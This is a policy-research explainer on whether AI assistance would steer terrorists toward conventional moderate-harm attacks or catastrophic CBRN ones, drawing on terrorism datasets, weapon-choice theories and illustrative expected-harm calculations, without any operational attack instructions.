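# Would AI shift attackers toward easier, moderate-harm methods rather than catastrophic ones?

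## What does it mean for AI to "shift" attackers toward easier methods?

AI safety researchers and terrorism researchers have tended to worry about different violent uses of AI. The companies that build the most capable AI systems guard most heavily against help with weapons that could kill on a vast scale. Many terrorism analysts expect AI to matter more for shootings, bombings and other familiar attacks. On that view, more accessible know-how would mainly "shift" attackers toward easier methods that do moderate harm. But "shift" can mean several different changes, and the number of deaths would differ a good deal between them.

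AI companies' own policies show which harms they prioritize. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, plans extra protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The policy leaves many other harms to the company's general usage rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as well as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards (measures such as refusals, monitoring, account bans and reports to police) to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026)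 found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ban terrorist uses of their products, but none of their risk frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk area.

Analysts of terrorism start from the fact that attackers usually use conventional weapons. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), expect AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent but not to dramatically increase highly sophisticated attacks. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that more effective conventional attacks are the most likely violent misuse of AI, and wants AI companies to take them as seriously as CBRN weapons. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, are more sceptical. They think AI makes some terrorist work more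 efficient but see little evidence that it adds much capability. These writers therefore disagree about how much worse AI will make ordinary attacks.

### Harm, knowledge and risk

A moderate-harm attack kills between one person and several hundred, almost always with conventional weapons such as firearms, explosives, vehicles, blades or fire. A catastrophic attack kills thousands or more. Because these categories are based on deaths, they only partly match the division between conventional and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. The 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty people, and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft. Counting deaths alone would also miss failed catastrophic attempts, such as a plot meant to kill thousands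 that kills a handful.

Other writers draw the line elsewhere, and OpenAI has used two different thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its later governance framework, written to comply with Californian and European rules, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Paris attacks of 2015, which killed 130 people, would pass the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. By comparison, the Global Terrorism Index recorded 5,582 deaths in 2,944 incidents in 2025, or about two deaths per incident, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge*.

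Knowledge cost is the time, effort and risk involved in learning how to carry out a given type of attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that a manual cannot answer questions, while a human mentor can but may turn out to be an informant. An AI system offers some of the mentor's flexibility without involving a second person, but the company that runs it may notice the conversation, and its records may become evidence. Besides knowing the method, attackers need materials, money, nerve and tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and cannot be learned from written instructions.

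Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available sources, such as a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to non-experts, comparing those with and without access to a model when both have public tools. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to society beyond what would exist without it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the analyst first estimates the baseline risk without AI from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much AI adds.

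How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a model's marginal risk is small if it only reproduces abilities that are readily available elsewhere. But those other sources increasingly include AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a company that compares each new model with last year's models may find a small increase every time while the total risk climbs. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by measuring help to novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

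Expected harm puts numbers of attacks and their severity on one scale. For each type of attack, one multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and by the harm a success does, and then adds up the types:

expected harm = sum over attack types of (attempts × chance of success × harm per success)

Kempkey and her co-authors apply this product to catastrophic terrorism and consider which of its three factors AI could change. In the near term, they judge it a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will increase the number of attempts, and make the same judgement about the success rate. They think an increase in severity is unlikely, because planning help does not remove the physical barriers. They expect the pressure on all three factors to grow as AI systems become able to act more independently. They are judging only the direction of these effects, and they warn readers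 not to infer that the effects are large.

### Diversion, growth and escalation

The attack mix is the number and share of attacks of each type in a given period. AI could change it in three ways that people loosely call a shift.

Diversion, the literal meaning of a shift toward easier methods, happens when people who would have attempted a catastrophic attack choose an easier one instead. Growth happens when moderate-harm attacks become more numerous or more competent while catastrophic attempts stay the same, so nobody has to change plans. Brobst has growth in mind when he compares the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. Escalation happens when people who would have made a moderate-harm attack attempt a catastrophic one instead, because the learning it takes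 now looks manageable.

| Kind of shift | Moderate-harm attacks | Catastrophic attempts | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | More | Fewer | Falls, unless catastrophic attempts hardly ever succeed |
| Growth | More, or deadlier | Unchanged | Rises |
| Escalation | Fewer | More | Rises, unless catastrophic attempts hardly ever succeed |

Shifting an attacker from a catastrophic method to a moderate-harm one can raise expected deaths if the catastrophic attempt was very unlikely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a moderate-harm attack has a 50% chance of killing 10 people, which makes 5 expected deaths per attempt. If a catastrophic attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people, it carries 100 expected deaths, and each attacker who switches to the moderate-harm method lowers the total by 95. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the catastrophic attempt carries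 1 expected death, and switching raises the total by 4. Whether the shift reduces harm therefore depends on the catastrophic method's success rate, which nobody can observe directly.

The share of catastrophic attempts is also easy to confuse with their number. Suppose, in another invented case, that attackers make 100 moderate-harm attempts and 1 catastrophic attempt in one year, then 300 and 2 the next. The catastrophic share falls from about 1.0% (1 in 101) to about 0.7% (2 in 302). An observer who reports that attackers have moved toward moderate methods is right about the mix, but catastrophic attempts have doubled. With the first set of invented odds, expected deaths rise from 600 to 1,700, and the catastrophic part rises from 100 to 200. This can happen without anyone giving up a catastrophic plan for a moderate one. The extra catastrophic attempt may come from a person who escalated,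 or from one who would otherwise have attacked no one.

### Kinds of attacker

How AI changes the mix of attacks depends on what was holding each attacker back. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has. If that is so, easier access to knowledge should produce some escalation. Kempkey and her co-authors agree that capability matters, but they also count lack of desire as a barrier. Where desire is missing, easier access to knowledge leads at most to growth. Each claim can be true of different people.

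Lone individuals have no organisation to train or restrain them, and START InSight (2026) classes 92% of the European incidents it counted in 2025 as individual, non-organised and often improvised. Because these attackers start with so little knowledge, they have the most room for uplift in theory, and Brobst expects them and small cells to benefit especially. A small cell can pool money and skills, but each extra member is another person who might talk, so an AI system that stands in for a missing specialist could be attractive. Byman and Subrahmanian observe that many such attackers fail through stress, inexperience or poor logistics. Advice does not fix all of these problems, but growth still seems the most likely result for most of this group.

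Established terrorist organisations can already teach their members, so a given piece of advice adds less. They also tend to be conservative about methods, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and may expose the network to the police. Insurgencies, armed groups that fight a government over territory, also have fighters, weapons and combat experience. They make up a large part of any global total, since Kempkey and her co-authors cite findings that 98% of terrorism deaths occur in countries in conflict. They are also taking up AI. *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (*Small Wars Journal*, 2026) describes interviews by the researcher Antonia Juelich with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group. She concludes that AI is becoming an organisational capability there and is no longer just a propaganda tool. But an insurgency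 that depends on local people for recruits, supplies and legitimacy has reason to avoid indiscriminate mass killing, so AI would more plausibly improve what it already does.

Cults and nihilists lack that restraint. Byman and Subrahmanian see the greater biological danger in people who want mass death or the end of the world and have no constituents to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack, sought biological weapons but achieved only limited weaponisation, despite having numerous scientists and engineers. Easier access to knowledge could matter most for catastrophic attempts by groups like this, which have the desire but lack the capability. Only people who want a catastrophic attack can be diverted to an easier one. Such people are few, so their choices would barely change the total number of attacks.

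### What would count as evidence

Growth should be the easiest change to see. One would expect more attacks, a higher proportion of completed attacks or more deaths per attack than earlier trends predicted, with the increase concentrated among attackers who used AI. However, terrorism deaths fell by 28% and incidents by 22% between 2024 and 2025, and changes that large, driven by wars and politics, could easily hide or mimic an effect of AI. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* notice (2026). These cases show that attackers used AI, but showing uplift would require a comparison with what the same people could have done without it.

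Diversion is harder to detect, because its main sign is an attack that did not happen. The best evidence would be interviews, court files or chat records showing that people seriously pursued a catastrophic plan and dropped it after finding an easier one. Fewer CBRN plots would be consistent with diversion, but better policing and effective safeguards would also reduce the number.

To detect escalation, investigators would check whether suspects in CBRN cases had previously carried out conventional attacks or abandoned plans for them. They would need to include plots that failed or that police stopped early, because death counts alone would provide almost no evidence. The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If catastrophic attempts occurred independently at a steady average of one a year (an invented rate), chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of years. A rise from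 one to two, as in the example above, would therefore be very weak evidence of escalation, and the case for it would have to rest on what investigators learned about individual plotters.

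## Which weapons do attackers choose, and why?

Most terrorists use guns or bombs, as they did long before AI systems could offer advice. According to Byman and Subrahmanian's CSIS brief, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Attackers may keep to these weapons because they can't do anything more destructive, or because they don't want to. The reason matters because AI can add to people's abilities by making know-how easier to get, but this does much less to change what they want.

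### The record of weapon use

Researchers usually count attacks with the Global Terrorism Database from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. In *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks*, Tin, Margus and Ciottone (2021) searched it for the years 1970 to 2019 and found 168,003 attacks after excluding ambiguous cases. Explosives accounted for 48.8% of them, firearms for 26.8%, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for about 0.2%.

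These attacks killed 339,435 people, an average of 2.14 per attack. Guns and bombs accounted for 75.6% of the attacks and 67.1% of the deaths, or about 1.8 deaths per attack, compared with about 2.7 for all other attacks. The other attacks include those using the hijacked aircraft of 11 September 2001 and those whose weapon nobody identified, so their higher average does not show that other weapons are generally deadlier. The standard deviation was 10.2 deaths, almost five times the average, so a small number of very deadly attacks pulls the average well above the typical toll.

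Deaths per attack also depend on what the attackers were trying to do. In the United States between 1970 and 2014, 40.2% of attacks with firearms killed someone, compared with 4.3% of attacks without them, according to START's *Terrorist attacks involving firearms more likely to be lethal*. Part of the gap is because people who set fires or plant explosives may intend only to damage property. A class of weapon can therefore have a low death rate because attackers weren't trying to kill anyone, as well as because their attacks failed.

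Weapon use varies by place too. START (2015) found that firearms were the main weapon in 13% of American attacks between 1970 and 2014 but in 37% of attacks elsewhere. TRENDS Research, a think tank, found that attackers used explosives or firearms in 90% of successful attacks in each region it studied except North America and Western Europe. Attackers in those two regions used a wider mix of weapons, including more vehicles and blades.

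The worldwide figures mostly reflect the choices of a few large armed organisations. According to the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), four groups caused 3,869 deaths in 2025, or 70% of all deaths from terrorism: Islamic State, the Sahelian al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, the Pakistani Taliban and the Somali group al-Shabaab. Their choices are weak evidence of what a lone individual in a rich country would do with better advice.

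### Attacks with CBRN weapons

START also maintains a database of CBRN plots and attacks by non-state actors. It includes abandoned plots and plots stopped by police, which the Global Terrorism Database mostly misses. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events between 1990 and the middle of 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Attackers used chemical agents in 83.5% of the 284 and biological agents in 9.9%. The last radiological attack or attempt on record was in 2009. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person.

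The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people, about two per attack, which is close to the average for terrorism as a whole. The true death toll is probably higher, because public reports do not give a reliable count for 28 attacks. Only 65 of the attacks are known to have killed anyone through the CBRN agent itself. The results of three of the best-known attacks differ greatly from the popular image of such weapons.

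| Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning in Oregon, 1984 | Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh | 0 | 751 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | The cult Aum Shinrikyo | 12 to 14, depending on the source | From over 1,000 to about 6,300 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | An army scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | 17 |

Sources give different death tolls for the Tokyo subway gassing because they counted at different times and in different ways. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) uses the 12 deaths cited in court cases against the cult's members. UPI (2010) reported that Japan's National Police Agency had raised the toll to 13 after a nationwide survey. A 14th victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, so 14 is the most up-to-date figure.

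Deaths are a safer basis for comparison than injuries. Injury counts for Tokyo vary much more than death counts. An early estimate of over 5,000 came from the fire department's records of people it took to hospital, while the police survey found 6,252 injured. Ackerman and Jacome say only that the attack injured more than 1,000. Binder's total for all 284 attacks, at least 5,845 injured, is lower than the police figure for Tokyo alone, so his database must use a smaller number for that attack. Tin and colleagues found an average of about 50 injuries per chemical attack and 29 per biological attack, but a few very large events such as Tokyo and Oregon raise those averages.

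Ackerman and Jacome distinguish CBRN weapons from weapons of mass destruction and conclude that no non-state actor has carried out a clear-cut attack of mass destruction. In the closest cases, either the attackers' intentions or the number of casualties is in doubt.

CBRN attacks have also come in clusters, each tied to a few organisations. Binder attributes the peaks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and all those recorded since 2021 were in Ukraine and Russia. Ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. There was no sign of a rise in the first year and a half after chatbots became widely available, but the data end in mid-2024, before the much more capable systems of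 2025 and 2026.

### Theories of weapon choice

Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism researcher, wrote in 1985 that terrorists appear to be "more imitative than innovative". Hoffman argues in *Low-Tech Terrorism* (2014) that this still held almost thirty years later. Terrorists have relied on guns and bombs for more than a century, and he gives ease and cost as the obvious reasons. When they do innovate, they usually adapt a familiar tactic, as the hijackers of 11 September did. Most would rather use a weapon with a modest but reliable effect than a more ambitious one that may fail.

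Hoffman also points out that unconventional weapons have disappointed users with far greater resources. Poison gas caused only 5% of casualties in the First World War, and chemical weapons caused less than 1% of Iranian deaths in the Iran–Iraq war. Seth Carus, a researcher at the National Defense University in Washington, compiled about 200 incidents of biological terrorism and crime and found no more than ten deaths. An attacker who knew this history would have had good reason to choose conventional weapons. But these results depended on the knowledge and skills people had, so they cannot show what attackers would choose if unconventional weapons became more dependable.

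Other researchers have listed the properties that make a weapon or technology attractive to attackers. In 2007, Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine, under the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Their list comes from situational crime prevention, a school of criminology that tries to reduce crime by removing opportunities for it. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin focused more on how new technologies spread to violent groups and individuals. Under her theory of lethal empowerment, they tend to adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, useful for many purposes, mature, commercially available and customizable.

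Clarke and Newman list nine factors in weapon choice, only one of which is destructive power. Cronin lists ten, and the closest to destructive power is effectiveness. Both lists help explain why attackers pass over weapons that could in principle kill far more people. Cronin's list also fits AI chatbots well, since they are cheap, simple and widely available. But the weapons a chatbot can discuss are not necessarily as attractive, because advice alone does not make a weapon obtainable, safe or reliable.

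Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reduced the 19 items on the two lists to three categories. Capability is what the technology can do, or what the attacker believes it can do. Availability is how easy it is to use, or seems to be. Effect is what it achieves, both physically and in the minds of the public. They draw on affordance theory, the study of what a tool allows a particular user to do. The theory includes false affordances, where a tool appears to offer something it does not. Attackers act on their beliefs, so a chatbot that made a catastrophic method seem more manageable than it is could lead someone to attempt an attack that would probably fail.

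Glazzard and his co-authors warn that nobody has tested or validated either list. Neither list assigns weights to its items, so neither gives a clear prediction when a weapon scores well on one item and badly on another. Because the lists describe what attackers in general find useful, they may not apply well to the rare person who cares about destruction above everything else.

### Ability and motive

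Ability limits which weapons attackers can use. Binder finds that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience. Ackerman and Jacome add that acquiring a harmful agent is only part of the problem, because the scale of the harm depends almost entirely on how well the attacker can deliver it, and delivery often takes further skills and resources. Some of these skills depend on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot may not be able to supply.

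Many attackers would not cause mass death even if they could. Jenkins made the classic case for this in the 1970s, writing that terrorists want a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. *CBRN Terrorism*, an online threat assessment, recounts that he later revised this to account for terrorists who want both.

Some attackers hold back because they need to keep their supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, and that even groups that kill many civilians often want a symbolic or political effect. Islamic State was willing to commit horrific violence, but it had constituents and would not have wanted to harm large numbers of them.

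Fear of retaliation can restrain even a group with apocalyptic goals, if it wants to survive. *CBRN Terrorism* suggests that a major CBRN attack might be a poor strategy for such a group because of the response it would likely provoke. This argument is weakest for individuals who expect to die in the attack and for groups that believe the world is about to end.

Unpredictable effects also deter attackers. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, attacked a military base with gas. According to Hoffman, the wind changed and blew the gas back into their own lines, and nobody died. A weapon that may harm its own side is a poor choice for an organisation with territory and fighters to protect. A contagious disease would be an extreme example, because nobody could confine it to the enemy.

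Lack of ability and lack of motive are hard to tell apart because both predict few catastrophic attempts. Suppose that, of 1,000 violent groups, 990 do not want to kill thousands of people and the other ten do but lack the skill. A researcher who looks only at attacks would see no catastrophic attempts and could not tell the two kinds of group apart. But easier access to knowledge could lead to more attacks by the 990 and catastrophic attempts only by the ten.

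Attackers may also choose CBRN weapons for reasons other than mass death. Ackerman and Jacome list several, including denying an enemy the use of an area, attacking covertly, gaining status among rivals and causing fear. A small attack with a feared weapon can serve all of these aims. In START's records, which go back to 1932, 12 individual users carried out plots that killed five or more people each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives.

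### Which organisations pursue CBRN weapons

Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, statistically compared terrorist organisations that sought CBRN weapons with the majority that did not. Organisations with more alliances were more likely to seek the weapons, as were those based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong links to the global economy. They found no significant relationship between religious ideology and seeking CBRN weapons.

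START's *Terrorist Groups and Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes the sample behind this work, which covered 395 groups active between 1998 and 2005. Of these, 22 (5.6%) had used or pursued CBRN weapons, but the researchers put the average probability for any one group at 1 to 2%. The lower figure is probably the model's estimate for a typical group, while the raw share includes a few groups with many risk factors. With only 22 positive cases, reclassifying a handful of groups could change the results. The project's preliminary analysis also linked pursuit of CBRN weapons to large membership, a factor absent from the published abstract.

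A later study, *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023), analysed yearly data on 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012. It used a group's characteristics in one year to predict whether the group would pursue or use CBRN weapons in the next, which makes it less likely that the pursuit caused the characteristics. It also took account of whether a group was already involved with such weapons.

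The new finding was that groups that attacked cultural or heritage sites were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons. The proposed explanation is that both reflect a willingness to break taboos for publicity and shock. In the model, a group with no alliances that had not attacked a cultural site had less than a 1% chance of CBRN activity in the following year. The chance was almost 6% for a group that had attacked such a site, and nearly 50% if it also had more than ten alliances. These estimates rest on little evidence, because the data contain only 11 cases of a group attacking a heritage site in a given year, spread over eight groups.

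Alliances mattered in both studies, perhaps because allies pass on skills and materials or make the weapons seem acceptable. Moving from the fewest alliances to the most raised the estimated probability by about 25 percentage points, and the wealth of the host country and the severity of the surrounding conflict had effects of similar size. A group's size, age, religious ideology and the number of people it had killed made no significant difference. The finding about past killing goes against the intuition that the deadliest groups are most likely to want deadlier weapons.

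*Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, which used another dataset, reached a different conclusion about religion. It found that the strongest predictors of pursuit were acting as an individual, having an ideology inspired by Islam, and living in a country with little ethnic division (low ethnic fractionalization). The 2012 and 2023 studies covered only organisations, so they could not detect anything about individuals. The studies also compared different populations, which may explain much of the disagreement. Binder's data link Islamists to 199 of the 593 events, but raw counts cannot settle the disagreement because whether that share is disproportionate depends on how many Islamist plotters there were in total.

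All of these studies measure pursuit of any CBRN weapon, however small the intended attack. The 2023 study had too few cases to analyse the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction separately. The studies' results therefore indicate which groups are drawn to feared or taboo weapons, and are only indirect evidence about which groups want to kill thousands.

### Attackers who want mass casualties

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of an organisation with both the desire to cause catastrophic harm and substantial resources. Shoko Asahara founded the cult in Japan in 1984, combining Hinduism, Buddhism, Christianity and yoga, and it attracted young people disillusioned with materialism. According to ABC News, he taught that death could elevate the victims' spirits and justified killing as a virtue. This belief removed the moral restraint that most groups have, and the cult did not depend on public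 goodwill.

Asahara was also personally fascinated by the weapons themselves, a fascination Ackerman and Jacome call almost fetishistic. He even wrote odes to the nerve agent his followers later used. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult experimented unsuccessfully with several biological agents. Its best-known attack, on the subway, used a chemical weapon instead. Bale and Ackerman cite the assessment that Aum was the first non-state group to use an actual chemical warfare agent.

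Aum's history can support opposite conclusions about AI. The group had money, trained people and several years, yet it killed only 14 people on the subway, which suggests that motive and book learning are not enough. But many of its failures were technical, and a similar group might do better with good advice. The case also shows how much a leader's preferences can matter, because Asahara's fixation kept the group from simply comparing weapons by cost and reliability, as theories of weapon choice would suggest.

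Al-Qaeda's leaders have wanted weapons of mass destruction for decades, and *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) documents their statements. Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. In 2022 the group's media arm released a book by the late Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy leader, which told jihadists they must strive to possess such weapons. In June 2025 a senior figure in its Yemeni branch repeated that preparations were under way for an attack on the United States larger than that of 11 September 2001.

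Harmouch attributes the absence of such an attack to pressure from the United States and its allies, who destroyed laboratories, killed specialists and disrupted plots. She denies that al-Qaeda lacked intent or even technical capability. In START's data, Binder finds that changes in the number of abandoned or intercepted plots appear to follow periods of stronger enforcement, which offers some support for the importance of policing. Glazzard and his co-authors instead think attackers have rarely used chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely because they are difficult to make and use. They write that al-Qaeda invested significant resources in researching these weapons but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. Both explanations may be partly right, since a group under constant pressure has little chance to learn how to make and use them.

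The leaders' statements are also weaker evidence of a plan to kill thousands than they appear. Propaganda is meant to frighten enemies and impress recruits, and some of it presents the weapons as a deterrent. Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that possession was essential but that "their use depended on the actions of the enemy". The leaders also don't speak for every affiliate. JNIM and al-Shabaab are insurgencies, which have reasons to avoid indiscriminate killing.

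The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has recently publicised another category, "nihilistic violent extremists". It defines them as people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from a hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse. Byman and Subrahmanian write that many of them seek mass casualties. Without a community to represent, such people would also have little reason to fear retaliation against one.

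It is harder to say how many nihilists want to kill thousands of people, because "mass casualties" can also describe the aim of a gunman who hopes to kill dozens. START's breakdown of CBRN events has categories for cults, Islamists, the right wing and others, but none for nihilists, so it cannot show how often they have sought such weapons. The FBI's definition also covers people with very different aims and abilities. The usual restraints are weak in this group, but its members may not have the patience or resources for a difficult project.

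### Do easier methods satisfy them?

If easier methods satisfied people who want mass casualties, better access to conventional know-how would tend to divert them from catastrophic plans. *CBRN Terrorism* points out that the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Mumbai in 2008 showed conventional weapons are enough to cause mass casualties. Because CBRN weapons are more difficult, even a group that wants a high death toll may reasonably choose guns and bombs.

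START's data give the most direct test available. Binder counted 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and confirmed that 12 of them (37.5%) led to a later conventional plot, so giving up a CBRN plan does not always mean giving up violence. If the 32 were a random sample, the true share would plausibly lie between about 23% and 55%, but they are only the cases that became public. The share among the 32 could also be higher, because some of the other 20 may have led to conventional plots that nobody connected with the earlier plan.

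Binder also raises the possibility that many people who carried out successful conventional attacks had first considered CBRN weapons and dropped the idea. Nobody has demonstrated this, and such people would rarely leave evidence of having done so. If this were common, attackers would already be switching to conventional weapons regularly, and AI would add to that existing pattern.

Attackers who switch from chemical to conventional weapons may not have been planning a catastrophe in the first place. In 2016 a couple in Britain planned an attack with a poison and then turned to an explosive. Nothing in Binder's account suggests that they had hoped to kill thousands, so they may have changed weapons without changing their ambitions. Most of the 32 abandoned plots could be similar, because most CBRN plots are small. The 37.5% figure therefore measures switching between classes of weapon, and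 is probably not much of a guide to people who set out to cause a catastrophe.

Attackers who switch to conventional weapons can also switch back. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney, directed by a controller in Syria, dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to bomb an aircraft instead. When the bomb plot failed, the cell returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped. The cell had not lost interest in chemical weapons when it switched to a bomb.

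Aum and al-Qaeda, the two groups with the best-documented interest in mass killing, also count against the claim. Aum kept working on unconventional weapons for years after its early failures, and al-Qaeda pursued them alongside its conventional attacks. Al-Qaeda's interest continued even after the success of 11 September 2001, and its leaders still speak of surpassing that attack. For such groups, conventional weapons were a stopgap. Easier methods may well satisfy attackers whose main aim is to kill a number of people, but there is little evidence that they satisfy those who want a catastrophe or are fixated on a particular weapon.

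Binder suggests that a government could conceivably decide against measures that would push plotters from CBRN to conventional weapons, because a conventional plot may be more likely to escape detection or succeed. The choice would depend on each attack's chance of success and scale, and present data are too thin to estimate either for individual plotters. Binder suggests that interviews with imprisoned or released plotters could greatly improve the evidence, although they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. His database relies entirely on public sources and contains no such interviews.

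## How much of the difficulty of an attack is a lack of knowledge?

AI systems mainly supply know-how, so they help an attacker most when know-how is what the attacker lacks. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, money and years to work, and many of its projects still failed. The most direct evidence on how much AI helps comes from experiments that compare people with and without AI. But the results are hard to interpret without some idea of how knowledge combines with everything else an attack requires.

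### What an attack needs besides know-how

Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, money, time, secrecy and nerve, and some attacks need helpers. These requirements often conflict. Helpers add skills but, like extensive testing, can endanger secrecy. Longer preparation may improve a plan, but it gives relatives, colleagues and investigators more time to notice.

AI can ease some of these constraints. It saves time and can stand in for a helper who knows the subject. It may also affect nerve, since a chatbot that validates someone's grievances could strengthen their commitment. But it does not supply materials, and Byman and Subrahmanian argue in their CSIS brief that it cannot replace the trust, coordination and real-world experience that advanced operations usually require.

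Know-how can be written or tacit. Written knowledge can be put into a text or diagram for a stranger to use, while tacit knowledge comes from practice. A cookbook gives the quantities and oven temperature for a loaf of bread, but bakers learn when to stop kneading by handling dough. AI systems should help most with written knowledge, because they learn largely from text. They may also pass on some tacit knowledge by answering questions when something goes wrong, as a mentor would. Attackers have to learn the rest through practice, which uses time and materials and makes them more likely to be discovered.

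### Why plots fail

Byman and Subrahmanian name poor logistics, stress and inexperience among the causes of failure. Better information could help with logistics, but it would do little about stress, and much of what an inexperienced person lacks is tacit knowledge. For biological weapons, they list tacit knowledge, laboratory infrastructure, materials, safety and organisational competence as major constraints. They think terrorist groups would probably need considerable expertise, funding and support to overcome them.

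Counts of past plots show how far attempts got, but not why they stopped. Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, used START's CBRN database to set benchmarks for a study of AI uplift. Their figures cover 518 chemical, biological and radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. In 240 of these (46%), the plotters used an agent, and 11 (2%) led to 100 or more casualties. Many of the plotters never intended mass killing, so the 2% is not a success rate for such attempts. The 46% may also be too high, because quietly abandoned plots are less likely than attacks to appear in a database.

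Materials can be an obstacle that knowledge does little to remove. Gupta and colleagues cite 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and the material was recovered in 19 of them. The count leaves out thefts that nobody discovered.

Technical failures stalled Aum's weapons programme, while Harmouch blames outside pressure for stalling al-Qaeda's. These explanations overlap, because a group that loses specialists to outside pressure also loses their tacit knowledge, which its documents do not preserve. An AI system might replace some of that knowledge, but the group would still have to rebuild the specialists' practical skill under the same pressure.

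### Two models of success

One way to combine these requirements is to treat an attack as a series of stages and multiply the chances of getting through each of them:

chance of success = knowledge × materials × secrecy × nerve × any other stage

This assumes the stages are independent, meaning that getting through one doesn't change the attacker's chance of getting through another. The numbers below are invented.

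Suppose that in a simple attack, the attacker has a 0.9 chance of obtaining the materials, a 0.8 chance of avoiding detection and a 0.7 chance of keeping their nerve. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If the chance of having adequate knowledge is 0.3, the attack succeeds 0.504 × 0.3 = 15.1% of the time. If AI raises that chance to 0.6, the success rate doubles to 30.2%.

Suppose that in a complex attack, the attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting the materials, a 0.2 chance of keeping the plan secret and a 0.02 chance of having the practical skill. The chance of succeeding at all three is 0.002. If the chance of getting the necessary knowledge is 0.05, the attack succeeds 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 attempts. If AI raises that chance to 0.5, the success rate rises tenfold to 0.1%, or once in 1,000 attempts.

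AI raises the simple attack's chance of success by about 15.1 percentage points and the complex attack's by only 0.09, although the complex attack's chance rises far more in proportion. AI therefore adds more expected harm per attempt to the complex attack only if a successful one is more than 168 times as deadly as a successful simple one (0.1512 ÷ 0.0009 = 168). If the simple attack kills 10 people, the complex one would have to kill more than 1,680. If it killed 10,000, AI would add 9 expected deaths per attempt, against about 1.5 for the simple attack. But if people attempted the simple attack more than about six times as often, it would still account for more of the added deaths.

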